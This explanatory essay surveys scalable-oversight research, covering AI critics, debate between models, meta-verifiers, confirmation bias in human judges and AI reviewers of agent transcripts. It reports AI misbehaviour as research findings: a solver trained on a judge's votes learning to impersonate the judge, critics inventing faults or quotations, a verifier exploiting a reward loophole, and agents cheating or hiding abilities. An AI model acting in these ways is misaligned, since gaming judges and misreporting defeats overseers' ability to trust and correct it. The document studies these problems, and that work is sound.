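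In an experiment, Guan and colleagues used a small image classifier in place of human judgement. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six of the image's pixels, and the task was to take a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The checker typically needed only 74 to 80 of them. At the largest sizes, the program that produced the proof took about 60 times as long as taking the vote itself. The researchers acknowledge that the checker could have estimated the majority from about as many randomly chosen guesses without a proof. So the experiment shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but not that it saves work on a task where the judge needs a model's help. The researchers also chose images whose votes were not close.

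For fragile tasks, where one wrong answer can change the conclusion, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) propose in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* that the source digitally sign each answer. The model can then prove that it used only signed answers, and anyone can verify the conclusion without asking the source again. This can save a lot of human checking when the source is a hospital database that signs records automatically. If the source is a person, that person still has to answer every question while the model works. The human effort then moves from checking the result to producing it, and falls only if several people would otherwise have repeated the checks. A signature also guarantees only where an answer came from, so the database will still sign a record that wrongly lists a transfer as a new admission.

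## What AI critics add, and what the judge must then check

A critic searches the answer for faulty steps, whereas random sampling leaves it to chance whether the judge sees one. The critic may also report that it found nothing wrong. It can be a second model or another copy of the model that wrote the answer. The judge reads the answer and the critique before giving a verdict.

An AI critic helps if a fault is easier to confirm than to find, as the transfer error is. Once the critic has named the lines of code, a programmer can run them on the records of one patient who changed hospitals and see whether the count is one or two.

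The judge must now tell real faults from invented ones. Suppose the ministry's report is sound, but the critic wrongly flags 2% of its 2,000 steps, raising 40 false alarms. If the judge takes an invented fault for a real one 5% of the time, the chance of rejecting the sound report is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. To get this down to 4%, the judge would have to be wrong about only one false alarm in 1,000. A critic that raised four false alarms would make the judge's job much easier, but it might also miss more real faults.

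### Early critics for summaries and code

In their 2022 experiments, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from a model. Those with critiques listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. Because people might have accepted bad critiques, the researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers judged 71% of the faults listed with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it, so the extra faults were about as likely to be real. The critiques therefore helped people find more faults in the time they spent, though people first had to write the critiques that the model learned from.

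Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. People found something wrong with more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. This was partly because the summaries were better, but even among summaries where people had found a fault, critics did worse on those from larger models. Overall, critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this to continue, and the pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting words alphabetically.

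They also found that models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed but couldn't write a critique that showed why, in which case they give a judge little help. The gap between noticing flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink as models got larger.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers therefore knew of at least one bug in each program and could check whether a critique mentioned it. They also asked the programmers to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT then learned from people's ratings of critiques.

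It caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, although they typically spent 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. The more complaints a critique contained, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance by generating 28 possible critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

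predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which value of λ would be best for training a model.

People who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mostly filtered what the model had found. They still reported more invented bugs than people who worked without a critic.

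CriticGPT also reviewed training examples that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and, in 24% of cases, lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of examples rated flawless. The critic found problems that people had missed, but about three in four of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

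The programs in these tests were mostly short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. The ministry's estimate has that kind of fault, since 12 defensible choices all push it upwards and no single passage contains the problem. The researchers also did not train a model on the improved verdicts. They warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which might make training worse.

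### When a critique improves the verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a critic helps a judge that is a weaker AI model. A strong model solves a problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. The two argue for two rounds, and then the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own solution, so it never has to argue for an answer it would not have given.

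The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A computer could score every solution, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. It combines two scores, one for how well the judge recognises correct solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each is

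F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

and macro-F1 is their average. For wrong solutions, a hit is one that the judge rejects, a miss is one that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a correct solution that the judge rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 is right 75% of the time, but scores 0.86 on correct solutions and zero on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. A judge who accepts 70 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is right 85% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

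The table shows results for the five pairs of models. The last three columns give the share of all solutions on which the judge or critic was wrong.

| Strong model and judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge's errors with the solution only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 points | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 points | 24% | 9% | 9% |
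| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 points | 37% | 22% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 points | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points | 25% | 24% | 23% |

Simpler instructions improved the judge's verdicts under consultancy, which reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. The gains on the three successful pairs therefore range from about 7 to 16 points. The other two pairs showed no gain distinguishable from chance, though the tests could have missed a gain of three to five points.

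The researchers say a gain requires a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the criticism. The first condition held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at assessing solutions than at finding them, but this isn't enough for a gain if the judge can already assess solutions as well as the strong model can.

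To test the second condition, the researchers had another AI model read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether the judges had done any checking of their own, such as working through the code on a particular input. In the successful pairs, the judges had done so for 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, whatever the format. In the failing pairs, that share fell when the judge saw one critique as well as the solution, from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B.

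In one case, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of tests in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence. In a successful case, a critic complained that a program accepted impossible inputs. The judge made up a small test that neither side had mentioned, worked through it and found that the program failed.

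The two conditions are only a plausible explanation, because the data cover just five pairs. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the data can't show whether one would have been enough. No person had checked the AI reviewer's labels, although a fall from 67% to 16% is too large for a few mislabelled samples to explain.

### One critique, and what the judge contributes

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and one critique reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole exchange. For the largest pair on code, a verdict on an existing solution cost about 1.6 cents without a critic, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with the full exchange. One critique halved the judge's errors for about a third more money. Adding a second consultant also doubled the computation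 but did not produce a similar gain. These critics were free to agree with the solution, so the result may not apply to debates where models must argue for assigned sides.

The last two columns of the table show that, with a critique, the judge makes almost exactly as many errors as the critic, so a developer could save money by using the critic's verdict directly. A judge is useful mainly if the critic might mislead. But the critic's instructions said that it would win by being right, so no judge in these tests faced a critic that was trying to deceive it. The experiments show that a weaker judge can make use of a well-meaning critic, but not whether it could resist a dishonest one.

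The gain also depended on the capability gap between critic and judge. When the researchers replaced the judge in the largest code pair with a model as strong as the critic, the advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored much better than the weaker one without a critic, but about the same with one.

### Missed faults and invented ones

The critics objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of all code cases, but in less than 2% of all puzzle cases. A false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run the program, whereas anyone can test a false puzzle rule against the examples. The ministry could make invented faults easier to dismiss by asking critics to support each objection with a test that somebody can run, such as a patient record that the code would miscount.

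Missed faults were more common. The critics approved between about a fifth (Gemini) and about half (Opus and gpt-oss) of the wrong solutions. A critic's failure to find a fault is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. If 30% of reports like the ministry's contain a serious error and the critic misses half of those errors, about 18% of the reports in which it finds nothing will still contain one. On puzzles, judges and critics that approved a wrong solution had usually accepted its proposed rule and checked only that the solution followed the rule.

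Telling a judge to be more sceptical does not reliably help. The original instructions required the judge to give a concrete input on which a program failed before rejecting it. One judge met this requirement by inventing a bug in a correct program that both the solver and the critic had approved, even though the line above the supposed bug prevented it. Simpler instructions without this requirement improved Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts when it had no critic, but made gpt-oss-20B's verdicts worse in every format.

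Whether an objection counts as invented also depends on the answer key. The same researchers' automated review of BigCodeBench, a widely used collection of 1,140 programming tasks, flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. A critic could correctly predict that a program returning all ten dates would fail this test, but it would be wrong to call the program faulty.

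### Judges who already believe the answer

People who check an AI's answer usually know that the AI is right most of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this expectation affects their judgement. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They first answered alone and could then question an OpenAI chatbot. The chatbot had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

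Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but adopting its original answers would have given 75%. Half the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. It did help on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second study gave people more time and better means of checking. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer and explanation. The answers were again correct 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to look into when checking its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list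 and 74% without it. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was still true of a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the explanation, even if that part did not settle the question. In the same way, an epidemiologist could come to trust the figure of 4,200 after confirming that the ministry's report cites real studies and quotes them accurately, although neither check concerns how the code counts transfers.

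Another ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer were right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 of the others, and two did worse than nearly everyone. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer made anyone less accurate, but their results show no obvious benefit from seeing it.

The list of questions was a weak kind of help. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and none of the questions included a claim that something was wrong. A critic makes a specific objection, which is closer to the argument for the other answer in the first study. But unlike a debate, a critique can't hide which answer the AI prefers, because the judge has to read that answer to follow the critique, so the source of the bias remains.

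### Critics of critics

If judges struggle to recognise invented faults, a second critic could review the first. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, training rewarded it according to how close its score s′ was to the score s that a mathematician had given:

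reward = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This left a loophole. If a flawed proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving it 0.5 and describing a gap that wasn't there. To close the loophole, mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score justified by an invented problem earned little or nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise that rating, so the true improvement may be smaller.

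The need to check each checker, including the meta-verifier, can stop if each level has an easier task than the one before. A verifier has to find any gap in a whole proof, while the meta-verifier only has to decide whether a particular gap is real. Shao and colleagues report that models also need fewer examples to learn the meta-verifier's task. A single model eventually learned to do both, and no third level was necessary.

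In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without human help. The verifier examined each proof many times, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on whether to uphold each report of a problem. If enough reports with the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof received full marks. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Human experts gave the finished model 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For proofs of this kind, AI checking reduced the human work rather than moving it to a higher level.

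A critic of critics can only reject flaws that a critic has reported, not find ones the critic missed. Repeated examinations can catch missed flaws. If each examination has an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight examinations all miss it about 6% of the time, and 64 almost never do. But if the model can't detect a certain kind of flaw, it will miss it all 64 times. The proof then gets full marks, and the next verifier learns from it as an example of a sound proof.

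The regress may also continue where experts disagree about what counts as a fault. A critic might object that the ministry's report relies too heavily on a study from a country with much dirtier air. To judge that objection, a second critic would have to decide how much weight the study deserves, which is just as hard as the original question.

### Using AI to read 1,300 transcripts

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices in August 2026, examining how a large group of AI agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at a million tokens each, one person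 reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 37 years to read them all, so the investigators had to rely on AI reviewers.

The investigators spent roughly $400,000 to have AI agents do most of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote the warnings that came with the findings. The investigators called their AI reviewers "often-unreliable" and said the reviewers might have made errors that nobody caught. One model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as judges of the puzzles accepted the rule in a wrong solution. The method also did not protect against deceptive reviewers.

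To test how far such reviewers can be trusted, Hall and Thompson ran several models on a different set of transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on the innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. The models caught more cases only when they were allowed more false alarms.

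Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. A reviewer with an 80% detection rate flags 80 of them, along with 495 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven is real. It also misses 20 cases, which is why Hall and Thompson consider these models unsuitable where nearly every case has to be caught. They find them much more useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. If the reviewer's error rates are known, the estimate is

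(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The estimate here is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct even though most of the flags are wrong. But the estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the reviewer raised false alarms on 6% of innocent transcripts and the formula still assumed 5%, it would give about 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. To rule out such an error, people would have to read and label a sample of the new transcripts.

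## What experiments with two-sided debate have found

In most experiments on debate, the opponent has to defend a different answer, whereas a critic may agree with the answer it reviews. One of the two answers is right, so a judge who guesses is right half the time, and accuracy well above 50% looks like a success. But the judge may have done better only because the debaters passed on facts that the experimenters had withheld. A judge who had those facts from the start might not have needed a debate.

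### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters read the text and the judge did not, to imitate the gap between an expert and a layperson. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate and judge these questions in short debates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither one nor two turns of debate significantly improved these judges' accuracy.

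Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found a clear benefit with more practised debaters. They enlisted 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, and used science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software certified as genuine. The judge chose when to stop and received a score of

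log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. This encourages judges to state their real confidence and to stop once another round is unlikely to teach them much.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

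The judges' mistakes suggest that debate should work better with more skilled debaters. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, and better debaters would miss fewer. Better consultants, however, would more often obscure the relevant evidence, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model's scores decided which was the most persuasive. These were the judges' accuracies:

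| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This matters because training would push models to become more persuasive. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Julian Michael cautioned that the judge had been far too easy for a consultant to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In a later experiment with a better-calibrated judge, stronger debaters again led to more accurate verdicts.

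### What the hidden text contributes

Suppose a health ministry official has to judge whether the figure of 4,200 is right without opening the report. Two advisers who have read it argue, and one quotes the lines of code that count transfers twice. The official is now more likely to be right. This could be because the official has seen the decisive lines, because the opposing adviser has explained what is wrong with them, or both. An experiment that compares judges who see neither the text nor a debate with judges who see only a debate measures both effects together. To separate them, the experimenters have to give the judge the text and test whether a debate still helps.

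Khan and colleagues' results depend heavily on this choice of comparison. An AI judge using debate scored 28 points higher than one that saw only the question, but 17 points lower than one that had read the story. People who read a debate transcript of at most 900 words did only slightly worse than people who had read the story, which was more than five times as long. Debate therefore saves time for someone who can't read a whole 120-page report, although neither experiment tested whether a good summary or a search tool would have saved as much. The result also depended on software that could confirm each quotation. Software can confirm that a line of code is in the report, but not that the line means what a debater claims.

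Kenton and colleagues ran the missing comparison on nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four AI models as judges. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. On these, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but simply giving the judge the article helped more. On five sets, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw:

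| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

The researchers suggest that the weakest judge could not use the debates and that the debaters were no more capable than the strongest judge, so debate had little to offer it. That leaves the two judges in between as the relevant ones, and only one of them improved. With a p-value of 0.037 and four judges tested, that improvement is weak evidence. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so the rebuttals, which are supposed to expose a liar, seem to have added little. Kenton and colleagues remained fairly optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates.

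### An adviser who has to be wrong half the time

In the consultancies above, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this rate as a worst case of training on human approval. It also gives the judge a 50% chance of being right before hearing any arguments, as in a debate. But a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time.

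If a consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, a judge who cannot check anything and always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend, the same judge can score much higher without being any better at judging. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer to 84% of Kenton and colleagues' questions with no hidden article, so the judge would be right on 84% of them. When answers are assigned, even a judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time can score at most 60%, which helps to explain the AI judge's 54% in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

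In general, if the consultant is right with probability p, the judge's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where a is the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and b is the accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Setting p to one half says little about a model that is usually right.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* to estimate a and b for people. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical. GPT-4o, which had scientific sources to cite, argued about questions such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

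Across all consultancy sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and would reach 76% if the consultant were right 84% of the time. The true break-even point is probably higher, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges do worse when a consultant has chosen a wrong answer than when it was told to defend one. This may be because models choose wrongly on the hardest questions. If judges' accuracy when the consultant defended a wrong answer fell to 20%, the consultant would have to be right about 78% of the time for consultancy to match debate.

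Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy when the model could choose its side. In the debates, a second copy defended the other answer. Debate no longer had the advantage in overall accuracy. Consultancy did better on questions with a hidden article. On the rest, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. But judges rejected many more of the model's wrong answers in debate than in consultancy, and somewhat more of its right ones. A developer who uses the verdicts for training may accept losing some right answers, because every wrong answer the judge accepts trains the model to repeat it.

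This resembles the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where reading an argument for each answer helped people on the questions the chatbot got wrong. People who read both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's view.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Debate may still help a judge who already believes something false. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream group, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Consultants talked these judges out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Much of debate's value for mainstream judges was that it protected them from a single misleading adviser, and the experimenters had ensured that half the advisers were misleading.

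*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges without expertise had to rely on the debaters for facts, even though the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges.

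Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but judges who ignored their beliefs and guessed at random would also have gone from 41% to about 50%, so roughly half of the improvement requires no insight into the topic. With about 90 judges in the debate group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the result after consultancy.

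Judging worked better when the researchers pooled several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence. The accuracy of the pooled verdicts rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, a group discussion after the debate added nothing. More confident judges were also right more often. Across two of the conditions, 61% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could train on only the confident verdicts, but would then pay for many that go unused.

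AI judges already knew much more about these topics, and debate affected them less predictably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and lost about as much after a consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold false beliefs. Debate corrected some of these judges, but made Claude Sonnet 4 keep the false belief more often. Replacing human judges with cheaper models is therefore risky, because debate can help one kind of judge and harm another.

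### Letting the models settle their disagreement

If two models disagree, a developer can ask them to work out why instead of asking each to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented such a procedure in July 2026:

1. Two different models each answer the question and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
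3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where the two models had initially disagreed and exactly one was right. They withheld no information from the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. They also tried double consultancy, in which both models argue for their own answers without seeing each other's arguments.

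| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On average, the debates helped the judge only by narrowing the choice to two answers. The judge scored under 20% alone, but one of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them by coin toss would have scored 50%. Double consultancy did better with the same two models, so the adversarial exchange itself seems to have done harm here.

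Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but not because the judges judged better. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues tallied, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy is then approximately

P(both agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q,

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side. The second term is tiny, so the judge hardly matters. On average, a developer would have done slightly better by skipping the procedure and taking the first answer from Claude or Kimi, each of which was the stronger model of its pair on all three sets of questions.

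The procedure also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. It moves the work of judging to the models, which the judge then has to trust. If they talk each other into a wrong answer, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will not catch it. With more capable judges, who could benefit from an argument, debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution.

### Debate as a way to train

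Most of the AI debaters in these experiments were already trained models that the researchers told how to argue. Training a model on the judge's verdicts may have different effects, because it gives the model thousands of chances to find the judge's weak spots. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such training on hard mathematics problems. One model played both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A smaller model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that went to her, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

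Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or Bob. Alice's rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

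The researchers got these results only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because when Bob could write at any length, long critiques won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. The limit also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues found that solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, which suggests that later rounds can help in training even though they made little difference in the 2024 tests.

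Debate training also took more steps to reach its best accuracy, and each step required extra computation for Bob's critiques. It still compares favourably, because no method in the study that used less computation produced such a model. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made Alice learn to fool it faster, and asking for numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy. But mathematics problems have definite answers that a judge can try to work out, and nobody has yet shown the same benefit for work without such answers.

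### Where debate has been worth its cost

Debate most clearly saves reading time for people who face a long document and can confirm quotations from it. When the judge can see everything, debate between models that have already been trained has not reliably improved verdicts. A November 2026 research note on reviewing research code found that debate did little or no better than a lone judge, and that any gain from splitting up the review was within noise. The exceptions mostly involve judges that are weaker than the debaters but can still check what they say. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise found that a critic helps only under similar conditions.

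Debate also gives judges some protection against a bad adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges of a debate were right 70% of the time. Judges with a single adviser were right 84% of the time if the adviser had the right answer and 37% if not. Using a debate instead of a single adviser therefore lowers accuracy by 14 points when the adviser is right and raises it by 33 points when the adviser is wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong, which an overseer usually doesn't know. These experiments also don't show how judges would do against a model with dishonest aims of its own, since most of the debaters were chatbots trained to be honest and then told to defend a falsehood.

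For the ministry, a debate over the hospital records has a good chance of being worthwhile, because an opponent can point to two rows in a table and an official can look them up. A debate about whether effects measured in cities also hold in the countryside is closer to the experiments on scientific claims. In those experiments, people judged correctly after a debate 70% of the time on COVID-19 and 58% on less familiar topics.

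## Combining remedies: which weaknesses cancel and which are shared

The ministry can combine several remedies. It could first split its report into questions that one specialist can answer. Two models could then debate the figure of 4,200, and the opponent singles out one question, whether the code counts each hospital stay once. A critic suggests testing this by running the code on a patient who changed hospitals. A programmer who might have spent an hour reading the code can now settle the question in five minutes. If a developer collects thousands of such verdicts, it can train a stronger model on them and use that model to screen reports that nobody has time to check.

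Each remedy makes up for a weakness in another. A debate opponent has a reason to raise problems that splitting can hide, such as the 12 choices that all push the estimate upwards. If a debate ends on a step that the judge still finds hard, a critic can make that step easier. Splitting, debate and critics all take human time for every report, whereas a trained model needs only computation. Training that model requires reliable labels, which the other remedies can supply.

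The combination works only if the remedies fail on different cases. Suppose the opponent and the critic are copies of one model that wrongly treats a transfer between hospitals as a new admission. The opponent will not raise the question, the critic will not suggest the test, and the model trained on the resulting verdicts will learn to approve code with the same error.

### Two checks that each miss 30% of faults

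Suppose two checks each miss 30% of faults, and the ministry accepts a report only if neither check objects. The share of faults that get past both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the miss rate and r is the correlation between the two checks' misses. If the misses are independent, r is 0 and 9% of faults get through. At a correlation of 0.5 the share is 19.5%. If the checks always fail together, r is 1 and the share is 30%, so the ministry has paid for a second check and gained nothing.

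The correlation can also be negative. If the critic concentrates on faults the opponent tends to miss, and this lowers r to −0.2, only 4.8% of faults get through.

Adding a second check can also mean rejecting more sound reports. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of them and these false alarms are independent, the ministry loses 19% of its sound reports instead of 10%. If both checks raise the same false alarms, it still loses only 10%. The ideal pair would therefore miss different faults but wrongly reject the same sound reports.

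### How similar models' mistakes are

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which makes them less independent as checks on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

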